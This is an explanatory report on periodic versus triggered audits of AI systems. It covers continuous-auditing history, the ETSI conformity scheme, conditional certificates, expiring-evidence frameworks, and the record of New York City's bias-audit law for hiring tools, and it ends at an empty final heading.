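# Triggered and periodic audits of AI systems: costs, benefits and failure modes

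## What audits, monitoring and triggers are

An audit of an AI system examines the system against stated criteria and produces a finding others can rely on. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or a contract. Auditors have traditionally done periodic audits, which take place on a fixed date or at a fixed interval. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. A triggered audit instead starts when a predefined event occurs, such as the release of a new model or a fall in accuracy.

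Monitoring and continuous auditing are easy to confuse with auditing. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, with no finding on whether the system meets the criteria. In continuous auditing, software automatically collects evidence and compares it with the criteria, in or near real time.

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that scores job applications, and a retailer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The software firm is the provider, which makes or serves the system, and the retailer is the deployer, which uses it. The provider retrains the model every month on recent applications, and an outside auditor examines the tool every January. By December, the retailer is using a model that has been retrained eleven times since the audit.

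The January examination is a periodic audit. A weekly chart of how many applicants the tool recommends is monitoring. If the retailer and the auditor agree that the auditor will return after any retraining that changes more than a tenth of the rankings, that extra visit is a triggered audit. If software runs a set of written fairness tests on every monthly model and files the results for the auditor, that is continuous auditing. People also use "periodic" and "triggered" to describe monitoring, which can be misleading. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists real-time, periodic and event-triggered forms of monitoring, so a monthly accuracy report is periodic monitoring, not an audit.

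The retailer's tool would also count as a high-risk system, meaning one used for decisions such as hiring, credit or medical care. Lawmakers attach special duties to such systems. According to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, ties a firm's obligations to the risk class of its system.

A label is the correct answer for a case, which an auditor or a monitoring program uses to score the system's output. In hiring, the closest thing to a label is how well a person did the job. This takes months to learn, and the retailer never finds out for the people it turned away. Drift is change over time in a system's inputs, in its behaviour, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If a new advertisement attracts younger applicants, the inputs have drifted. If a retrained model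 gives more weight to typing speed, its behaviour has drifted. If the retailer moves its staff from tills to warehouses, experience at a till may stop predicting who does well, even though neither the applicants nor the model changed.

### Why an alarm is not a finding

Say the retailer keeps a dashboard that shows the tool's impact ratio each week. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the reference group's. The retailer sets the threshold, the signal value at which an audit starts, at 0.80. In the second week of March, the tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 22 of 100 women. The ratio is 22/30, or about 0.73, so the dashboard turns red.

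At this point, the retailer knows only that the number crossed the threshold. The March retraining may have changed how the model scores women, but a recruiter may also have advertised an unusual job that week, or the counting software may have a bug. Chance is also a plausible explanation. With groups this small, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would appear about one week in five even if the tool recommended men and women at the same underlying rate. A trigger that fires when nothing relevant has changed is a false alarm, and the retailer can't recognise one from the dashboard alone.

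Turning the red light into a finding takes an audit, which *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) divides into planning, fieldwork and reporting. In planning, the auditor fixes the scope and assesses the risks. In fieldwork, the auditor gathers evidence from the developers' documents and from experiments on the system, then tests whether the system matches its specification. The auditor can also devise new tests where the developers' own look inadequate. The report sets out the results and recommends remedies. For the hiring tool, an audit would mean rerunning the March applications through the February model, checking the counts, and judging the result against what the law or the contract requires. A rejected applicant or a regulator could rely on the audit's findings, but could do little with a red light on the retailer's own screen.

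The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a system is working properly. Benbouzid and colleagues tried their procedure on an industrial tool that recommends settings for a safety-relevant component, where an engineer picks one of several ranked suggestions. Nobody was logging the engineers' choices, so it was impossible to check whether they were simply accepting the top suggestion. Without that data, no alarm could have been set up to detect the problem. The auditors found the gap by asking how people used the tool.

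An alarm can shorten the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a problem to its discovery. If the March retraining did harm women's chances, promptly investigating the alarm could establish this within weeks, whereas the next scheduled audit is ten months away. If problems begin at random times and a yearly audit catches all of them, the average delay is six months. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends designing monitoring to keep the average delay short and setting rules for escalation, such as an external audit, when the average exceeds a target.

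### Three kinds of trigger

A change trigger goes off when someone changes the system. For the hiring tool, the change could be every monthly retraining, or only a retraining that the provider announces as a new version. For deployers that rent a language model, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces that it will withdraw the model or redirect requests to another, or returns answers with a changed technical fingerprint.

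A signal trigger goes off when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, as the impact ratio did in March. An incident trigger goes off when somebody complains or reports a harm or failure. For example, a rejected applicant might write to the retailer, or a journalist might test the tool with invented CVs.

In practice, these triggers differ mainly in timing. A change trigger can go off before the new model has scored any applicants, but it will also go off for harmless changes. A signal trigger can't go off until enough data has accumulated, and an incident trigger can't go off until someone has noticed a problem and reported it. The categories overlap somewhat. Benbouzid and colleagues want the auditor to decide, when writing up one audit, what will start the next, and they give two examples: use of the system in a new social context, and a build-up of negative feedback. The new context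 is a change even if nobody modifies the model. The feedback consists of complaints, but it works as a signal if the auditor sets a number of complaints that will start an audit.

Internal auditors call triggered audits ad hoc reviews. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes these as unscheduled engagements that follow incidents, emerging risks or material changes. It notes that they pull auditors off other work and make demands on teams that may already be busy with the incident.

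A firm can combine schemes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most capable models, proposes timing each check by how fast its subject changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so they would get a deep assessment at intervals. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger reviews, and automated monitoring would cover the running service's behaviour. A scheme that relies mainly on triggers can also keep a scheduled audit, called a backstop audit, to catch what they miss.

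### From telephone bills to AI

Accountants worked out most of this before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1980s, a survey of internal auditing identified large corporate computer systems as a potentially very large risk, and researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built software to monitor such systems for the company's auditors. A Bell Labs paper, *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), described the approach. Later writers usually cite Vasarhelyi and Halper's account in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018).

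*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) uses billing to explain how the software worked. The software took copies of reports that the billing system already produced and extracted figures from them, such as the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious data errors, and the total dollars billed. It then checked whether the figures were consistent. Dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed error checks, plus or minus any change in the value of invoices held over. The auditors had to establish how many invoices to expect on a given day or week, allowing for the season, before deciding which departures should trigger an alarm.

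Experience led the team to want several levels of alarm. Minor alarms concerned the auditing software, and low-level operational ones went to the managers running the system. A more serious alarm brought in the auditor and started what Vasarhelyi called an "exception audit", and the most serious warned auditors and top management of a crisis. The accounting version therefore already separated the alarm from the audit. Its advantage was that tests auditors would normally perform once a year could run every day, with the auditor stepping in only for exceptions. Vasarhelyi acknowledged that starting up probably cost more than a traditional audit, and that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience needed to set the alarm thresholds.

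The idea spread, and *Continuous Auditing*, a 2018 collection of papers from the field, cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half the responding firms used some sort of continuous auditing technique, though that description could cover many practices. It also describes a system at Siemens in the United States, where an independent program read data from the company's business software and checked its controls. The team there concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of an auditor's procedure and judgment can be put into formal rules. They also found that preventing floods of alarms was critical, so they arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to the person whose role it concerned.

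In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) applied continuous auditing to AI. They reasoned that an audit is a snapshot, and a system that learns or adapts may comply when it is audited and fail to comply later. They define continuous auditing of AI as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically and continuously checks an AI system against the norms and standards that apply to it. The definition covers only the technical part, and they expect human auditors to work alongside it. By contrast, the definition that the Canadian and American accounting institutes adopted in 1999 includes the auditors' findings, which independent auditors issue in written reports at nearly the same time as the events they cover. The sense used here is closer to the definition by Minkkinen and colleagues.

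They then checked whether existing tools and frameworks were suitable for continuous auditing. Through targeted searches, they found 35 publications that offered a tool or framework for auditing AI, and gave each one point for every feature it had out of six: regular repetition, automation, real-time operation, data collection, criteria fixed beforehand, and attention to legal requirements. Seven scored five or six points, ten scored three or four, and eighteen scored two or fewer. Regular repetition was the rarest feature, even though it is most of what "continuous" means. They concluded that few existing frameworks were directly suitable for continuous auditing and that many covered only one sector or problem.

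The scores need careful reading because the searches were not systematic, the publications are from 2022 or earlier, and a point shows only that a publication addresses a feature, not that the tool catches anything. One of the high scorers was Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit. It has a dashboard for comparing how a model treats different groups, and it includes algorithms for reducing the disparities. This helps an auditor, but someone still has to decide which disparities matter. Minkkinen and colleagues also point out that opaque auditing software needs auditing itself, and so on without end, a problem the billing auditors hardly faced. They advise keeping such software simple and transparent. They add that continuous auditing seems best suited to a company's internal auditors, because it requires constant access to the system.

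### The case for triggers

The argument for moving from periodic to triggered audits, and for automating most of the work, depends on six premises. Later sections test each of them.

1. AI systems change materially between scheduled audits. In the hiring example, some of the eleven retrainings must alter the tool enough to put January's finding out of date.
2. The changes that matter show in measurable signals. If a retraining makes the tool worse or less fair, some quantity that the provider or the retailer can actually measure has to move.
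3. Thresholds can make alarms both prompt and few. A stricter threshold on the impact ratio catches trouble sooner and produces more false alarms, so there has to be a setting at which both the delay and the number of false alarms are tolerable.
4. The whole costs less for the same protection. "The whole" includes building and running the measurements, investigating the false alarms and paying for any backstop audit.
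5. The signals lead auditors to the right cases, even when the audited firm supplies them. The provider or the retailer will often hold the data, and either may prefer that the auditor stay away.
6. Automation can do the auditing that follows. Software would have to take over enough of the fieldwork and judgment after an alarm to reach a finding that others can rely on.

How many of these someone needs depends on what they propose. A retailer that keeps its January audit and adds a few triggers doesn't need the sixth, since people can do the extra audits, and it may accept a higher bill in return for finding problems earlier. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* takes a roughly similar position, treating continuous auditing as a complement to periodic audits. The standards body ETSI goes further in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled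 systems* (2026), where automated real-time checks replace periodic evaluation. If a firm drops the January audit on that basis, no scheduled audit remains that could find a problem the signals miss.

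## How a scheme of triggered audits works

TS 104 008, a specification ETSI published in January 2026, sets out a complete, largely automated scheme of triggered audits. A firm turns the laws and standards that apply to its AI system into numbers that software can check. The software checks them repeatedly and updates the system's status each time. ETSI offers this as one way to meet the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. The Act doesn't require this method, but ETSI expects that future European standards will probably call for continuous assessment.

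### From a legal duty to a number

Scoping comes before any software runs. The firm collects the requirements that apply to the system, from legislation down to its own policies, in one document called the conformity specification. Where sources conflict, binding law outranks harmonised standards, which outrank industry practice and company policy. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a law. Each source must also yield something measurable and contain elements that someone can audit continuously. These conditions make sense for an automated scheme, but they may exclude duties that nobody can express as a metric.

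The firm then translates the requirements into something it can measure, a step ETSI calls operationalisation. It names the quality at stake, such as accuracy or privacy, and the risks to that quality. For each risk it writes a specific requirement, and for each requirement it chooses a metric and a procedure for measuring it. It has to set how often the software will check each requirement and justify any threshold by the system's intended use. It also has to identify known sources of uncertainty in the measurement, including any AI inside the testing tool. If the firm decides to accept a risk instead of reducing it, the assessment no longer covers that risk.

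All this goes into a file that people can read and that configures the software. The firm's stakeholders approve the file at the start, and the automated checks rely on that approval until something significant changes. Because many systems contain parts from several firms, one firm's file can also query another's results. For example, the status of a bought-in language model can affect the status of the product built on it.

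One of ETSI's two invented examples shows how turning a requirement into a metric can change what is allowed. A company called ACME runs an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and drafts replies. Names, email addresses or phone numbers could slip into its summaries and logs. The written requirement allows no clear-text personal data, but the metric allows it in up to 0.5% of outputs and log entries. ACME's engineers considered zero impractical because detection tools raise false positives, and they judged a rate below 0.5% an acceptable risk.

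The sample report for July 2025 gives a reading of 0.3% and the status "conformant". At that rate, a scan of 100,000 outputs and log entries would flag about 300. Some of those would be scanning errors, and ACME may well be right about what is practical. But the software only checks the reading against the 0.5% threshold, so anyone who relies on the status also relies on the engineers' choice of that threshold.

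### What sets off a check

Once the file exists, the remaining steps repeat. Software gathers evidence from the system, such as log files, model weights, data samples and test results. It computes the metrics, compares them with the thresholds and writes a report that links each result to the relevant requirement. The report classifies the system as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.

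The last step in the cycle is to check that the firm has dealt with the findings. In a traditional audit, somebody verifies this afterwards. ETSI leaves it to the next round of measurement, so a repair counts as effective if the measured value is back within its limit.

Every cycle needs a defined trigger, and ETSI recognises two classes. Proactive triggers are planned, like a scheduled review or a system update. Reactive triggers respond to unplanned events, such as significant data drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. Deploying a new model always starts a check, and it counts as a proactive trigger because the firm can foresee it. The examples of triggers don't include complaints from people the system affects, although incident reports count as evidence once a cycle is under way.

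A trigger in this scheme starts a round of software checks, which is a much smaller task than a visit from an auditor. The reactive triggers also need some regular schedule of measurements, as in ETSI's other example, because software can't respond to drift unless it is already measuring it.

### A forecasting model that drifts

ACME Retail Analytics, also fictional, supplies a model that predicts a large online shop's sales of thousands of products for the coming week, so that the shop knows what to stock. If customers' habits change, current data will stop resembling the past sales the model learned from, and the shop may stock too much or too little. ACME's file therefore requires someone to detect and address significant drift, and links this requirement to the AI Act's articles on risk management and on accuracy and robustness.

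The metric is the population stability index, which compares the distribution of values in the training data with that in recent data and rises as the two diverge. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means stability, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate drift, and above 0.25 means major drift. ACME sets its limit at 0.20, within the moderate range. The software checks the index every day and whenever a new version of the model is deployed.

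The sample report covers the first week of August 2025, when the index is 0.27. The software marks the requirement as failed and changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)". It also records a repair plan, under which ACME must retrain the model on recent data and adjust the input scaling. The report is dated 7 August, and the repair is due on 15 August.

In this example, the high drift reading came from a scheduled daily check, not one triggered by drift. The failed reading leads straight to a repair plan, without an auditor. The sample report doesn't say the model is taken out of service, so the shop presumably keeps using its forecasts to order stock until the repair.

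The report also describes the index as above its limit for three consecutive days, though the metric in ACME's file contains no three-day rule. A real scheme would need to decide in advance whether to include one. Waiting for a third day above the limit filters out some harmless blips but adds two days to the detection delay.

The planned repair, retraining the model on recent data, will tend to lower the index whether or not it improves the forecasts. The index compares recent data with the model's training data, and retraining makes the two resemble each other again. The next check would pass, and ACME would treat the problem as solved at the follow-up step. To find out whether the repair had helped the shop, ACME would have to compare forecasts with actual sales. It could do this within a week or two, but the example doesn't include such a check.

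### Who draws the conclusion

The same report can be used in three ways. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own results and records its own status. In third-party assessment, an outside body gets access to the report and the evidence, possibly through an automated data feed, and reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits the report and issues or withdraws a certificate.

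Certification can go as far as what ETSI calls a "living certificate". The certification body's software would monitor the stream of evidence and could renew or revoke the certificate based on current data. The provider would be liable for the supply and integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially. A retailer with a certified hiring tool could then check on any day whether the certificate was still valid, instead of relying on an auditor's conclusions from January.

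*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a short account from Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German research institute whose staff developed the method, describes a less automatic scheme. The assessment report goes to a governing authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate. This matters to a provider because, without human review, it could lose its certificate over a faulty sensor or a bad batch of data.

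The provider keeps most of the control in every mode. It defines the scope, leads its translation into metrics, runs the measuring software and supplies the evidence. An outside auditor can verify or formally accept the scope and the metrics, and then judges the provider's evidence by the rules in the file. An auditor who works only from that evidence will have trouble noticing what nobody records, such as the unlogged choices that Benbouzid and colleagues found in their industrial audit.

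### The medical trial

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (Knoblauch and Shrestha, 2025) tried the method on a medical system that answers questions about images. The system's training data came from ROCO, a dataset of radiology images. The paper took its criteria from a questionnaire on AI in medical devices by the alliance of German notified bodies, the organisations that assess many medical devices before firms may sell them in the European Union.

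The aim was to turn the questionnaire's guidance into measurable attributes, so that software could do more of the assessment. Knoblauch and Shrestha applied only part of the questionnaire. Their proof of concept suggests that people can derive automated checks from the written guidance for some of the questions that assessors of medical devices ask, but it doesn't show that software could handle the whole questionnaire. A demonstration on one system also can't establish how many faults the scheme would miss in a hospital, or how many false alarms it would raise.

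Anyone repeating the trial would start from a newer text, Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, adopted this 28-page version jointly with the German alliance. It dates from two weeks after the London conference.

The trial wasn't independent either. Knoblauch works at the institute that developed the method, and the institute also played a key role in writing the specification, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. Developers usually run the first test of their own method, so this isn't a criticism of the work, but a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

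Outside AI, a European project called EU-SEC tested this kind of certification on two cloud services through which banks and regulators exchanged sensitive data. Software checked the services against a subset of the security requirements, and the certifying body in the pilot issued a certificate after a successful evaluation. For AI systems, the living certificate is still a proposal. Its developers have extended the method to general-purpose models in *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026), which also describes a declaration of conformity that stays "continuously valid".

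### Matching checks to the pace of change

ETSI makes the firm set a frequency for each requirement but gives no general rule for choosing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers one, tying the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. The deep assessments would come once or twice a year and would also cover an AI company's rules for approving releases, its response to incidents and its security. The triggered reviews would check whether the company had applied its controls and made appropriate decisions about risk. Automated monitoring would extend to the service's settings and the ways people use it. The schedule should also reflect how much a change could affect risk and how much confidence the audit is supposed to give.

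Under the proposal, each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model. It would also set out criteria for what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would drop to a lower standing or carry a flag until auditors had reviewed it. Companies would tell their auditors about changes in advance.

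A conditional certificate loses its standing when one of its assumptions stops being true, even if every number is still within its limit. In the forecasting example, by contrast, the status falls because a number crosses a limit. Suppose the software firm replaced the model inside the hiring tool. Under ETSI's scheme, the new model would go through the automated checks, and the tool would keep its status if it passed. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, the certificate would carry a flag from the day of the switch, whatever happened to the impact ratio, because the auditors had examined a different model. The auditors could also define their own metrics, whereas ETSI has the provider define them.

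A lot depends on how a material change is defined. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no agreement yet on what should trigger a new certification, such as how much a model's capabilities would have to change. If the threshold is low, a company that updates its model every few weeks could be flagged for much of the year, and customers might learn to ignore the flag. A high threshold would miss gradual changes.

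Parts of the design have precedents in other fields. Organisations with information-security certificates must maintain their controls continuously, and aviation firms must apply to amend their approvals when changes mean they no longer meet the requirements. But AI companies may change their products far more often than firms in those fields, and the effects of those changes may be subtle or slow to appear.

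*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, the second is a near-term goal for the leading companies, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Some tools for giving auditors deeper access have had small trials. For example, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested software that lets an outsider evaluate a model inside secure hardware while protecting both sides' information. They tested it only on small systems that weren't in production. Matching audit cadences to rates of change and issuing certificates that downgrade automatically are part of what the proposal calls its long-term vision.

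### Evidence that expires

*R-BED: Risk-Based Evaluability Design* (Srivastava, 2026) schedules reviews for individual pieces of evidence. An independent researcher published the framework in November 2026. It covers a whole working system, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. Each test result carries a record of the exact configuration that produced it and a date by which someone must review it.

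Srivastava separates four activities that the word "continuous" tends to run together:

- Calendar review takes place when evidence, or the permission to operate the system, reaches the end of its validity. It establishes whether both are still current.
- Monitoring establishes whether a measured signal has crossed a threshold. It doesn't show that the safeguards work.
- Scheduled challenge means causing failures on purpose, at intervals from a month to a year, to see whether the safeguards and the monitors catch them.
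- Event-triggered reassessment follows a change to the system, an incident or near miss, a crossed threshold or an expansion of what the system may do. It establishes which evidence still holds.

ETSI's cycle has no equivalent of the scheduled challenge, so a fault in the monitoring itself could go unnoticed. If the program that computes the hiring tool's impact ratio broke and kept repeating last month's figure, the dashboard would show no problem, just as it would if the tool were fair. Feeding the program a batch of deliberately skewed results would expose the fault.

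The framework also offers an answer to the problem of material change. A certificate under *Frontier AI Auditing* carries a flag as a whole, whereas Srivastava asks which pieces of evidence a change affects. Every piece declares the components on which it depends and how heavily. The size of the change then determines what happens to it:

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
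|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A person reviews the evidence | The firm repeats the test | The evidence no longer counts |
| Relevant | No effect | A person reviews the evidence | The firm repeats the test |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | A person reviews the evidence |

Srivastava gives the example of a hypothetical customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Four pieces of evidence support the permission to run it, and all four remain valid after a small edit to its instructions. A major change of model invalidates the test showing that the server blocks oversized refunds, so that claim goes back to "unresolved" and someone has to reconsider the permission to operate. The firm must also repeat the test that customers can't see each other's accounts, and a person must review the monitoring drill again. A separate drill that timed how fast staff detect trouble stays valid because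 it doesn't depend on the model.

The framework is also stricter about small samples. In the invented case, testers try 25 times to force through an oversized refund, and none succeeds. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.7% at 95% confidence, which is above the 10% limit, so the claim stays unresolved. After the firm adds a safeguard, an independent team makes 60 attempts without success. This lowers the upper bound to 6.0%, and the claim passes.

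ETSI's ticket example compares the measured figure itself with the limit. If ACME's scanner had found personal data in 3 of 1,000 outputs, the measured rate would be 0.3%, but the true rate could be almost 0.9%. Under Srivastava's rule, ACME would need more data before calling the assistant conformant. Fifteen cases in 5,000 outputs would also give a measured rate of 0.3%, but would narrowly pass.

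How often these steps happen depends on a system's tier. A system goes into the strictest tier if it could do serious harm and its safeguards lack evidence, its test results are out of date, or harm might occur before anyone detects it. That tier has daily automated signal checks, weekly human review and monthly safeguard retests, and permission to operate lasts at most 90 days. The loosest tier has monthly automated checks, yearly human review and yearly safeguard retests, and permission lasts up to 365 days. These numbers are not based on data. Srivastava calls them illustrative defaults, and each organisation has to set and justify its own.

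Srivastava's rules for changes don't cover the case that matters most for the hiring tool, in which small changes accumulate. Each monthly retraining might count as a patch, and a patch has no effect on evidence that depends on the model, but not critically. After eleven patches, the December model could rank applicants quite differently from the model audited in January, while that evidence remained formally valid. Srivastava advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change but doesn't say what it should be.

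The framework has not been tested on a real system. A short script reproduces the arithmetic of the refund example, and a public software package handles some of the record-keeping, but not the register of expiring evidence or the tiers. Srivastava proposes seven hypotheses for others to test. One is that assigning checks by the severity of possible harm prevents more harm than spreading them evenly or following the most frequent problems. Another is that teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost. This one may determine whether the approach is practical, because the savings on retesting depend on accurate lists of what each test relies on. If the firm lists no dependencies for a piece of evidence, it has to repeat the test after every change larger than a patch. An incomplete list is more dangerous, because the evidence will still appear valid after a change that has undermined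 it.

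## What yearly audits require and what they have delivered

Yearly audits happen whether or not an alarm has gone off, so a firm can't delay one by setting loose thresholds or leaving an awkward measure off its dashboard. The auditor can also examine parts of the system that nobody measures, as Benbouzid and colleagues did in their industrial audit. An outside auditor's findings don't depend on the firm's opinion of itself. If the auditor repeats the same tests each year, a regulator can compare this year's tool with last year's, which is hard to do when every audit follows a different alarm.

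A periodic audit has these advantages only if the rules governing it ensure them. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best public test of this for AI, because employers have to publish a summary of each audit and several groups of researchers have collected the summaries.

### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out the minimum contents of an audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each group's selection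 rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Many tools score applicants but don't select any. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the retailer, and 275 men and 225 women score above the median. The auditor would report the required impact ratio as 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. But if the retailer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and these are 65 men and 35 women, the impact ratio for interviews is about 0.54.

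An employer can rely on an audit for one year from the date of the audit. The guidance has no rule about changes to the model, so the retailer's January audit would still count in December, after eleven retrainings. The data can be older than the audit, since the city doesn't prescribe which period the audit must cover. An employer can also use an audit that pools data from several employers, provided that the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. A first-time user's audit may include none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements.

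Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on the results of an audit. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Who published an audit

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, a random sample from a list made up largely of firms that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, they found reports from 14 and notices from 12.

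Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so the 5% figure doesn't show that the other 95% broke it. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) nevertheless cites the 5% as a share of covered employers. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test. Two retailers could use the same hiring tool, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit.

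An employer whose audit can't be found might use no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might have put the report where nobody finds it, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell the innocent explanations from the others. They also wrote to employers with help from Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed.

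An employer couldn't avoid this audit by suppressing an alarm, but it could avoid it by describing its hiring process differently, or pay for an audit and keep the result private. The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold that a US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, uses to flag possible discrimination. There is some reason to doubt that this low count means the tools were fair. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, people in the audit industry said in those interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

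Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold bad results. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single continuing violation comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in such a case, so a lawyer might reasonably judge that publishing is the greater financial risk. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report showing low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. They say the pattern in their data is consistent with employers withholding bad results but doesn't prove it.

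### Comparing one year with the next

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 separate audits of particular tools and jobs. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Wright and colleagues, who counted individual ratios. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

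Their collection also provides a rough check on whether the audits were yearly. They could find follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools, and an audit from late 2023 wasn't yet due for renewal when the search ended.

Where a second audit did exist, comparing it with the first was often of little use. Employers and auditors tended to post the new report at the old web address, so the earlier one was lost unless somebody had saved a copy. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits. The reports also lacked version numbers or anything else that would identify a changed tool. If a tool's impact ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.85, a reader couldn't tell whether the vendor had improved the model, the applicants had changed or the auditor had picked different data.

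The quality of the audits also varied. Some used applicant scores that the auditor had generated with a random-number function, so their results didn't describe the tool. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and a few lacked these details for more than half. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked these details for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. Under this law, employers choose and pay their own auditors, and the city doesn't keep a list of approved ones.

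### An enforcement system that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. The commissioner also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

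Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 that offered another explanation for the lack of complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline as if to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

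The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has fully investigated these, so the true number could be lower. Compliance could be worse among companies that published no audit.

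The department didn't routinely check the dates of audits, so an employer whose yearly audit had lapsed would probably have heard nothing unless somebody complained. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in the collection by Gerchick and colleagues. The firm stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but its account of the main figures agrees with DLA Piper's.

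The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had acted only on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, monitor compliance with the yearly requirement and consult the city's technology office. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

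The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capacity, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city council is also considering a bill, Introduction 2602, that would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone markets, sells or deploys them. This would tie the examination to a system's launch instead of a date. Tomkowitz (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, arguing that the bill could work as an approval system for low-risk software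 and asking instead for risk assessments and documentation for high-risk uses.

### Which failures a trigger would cure

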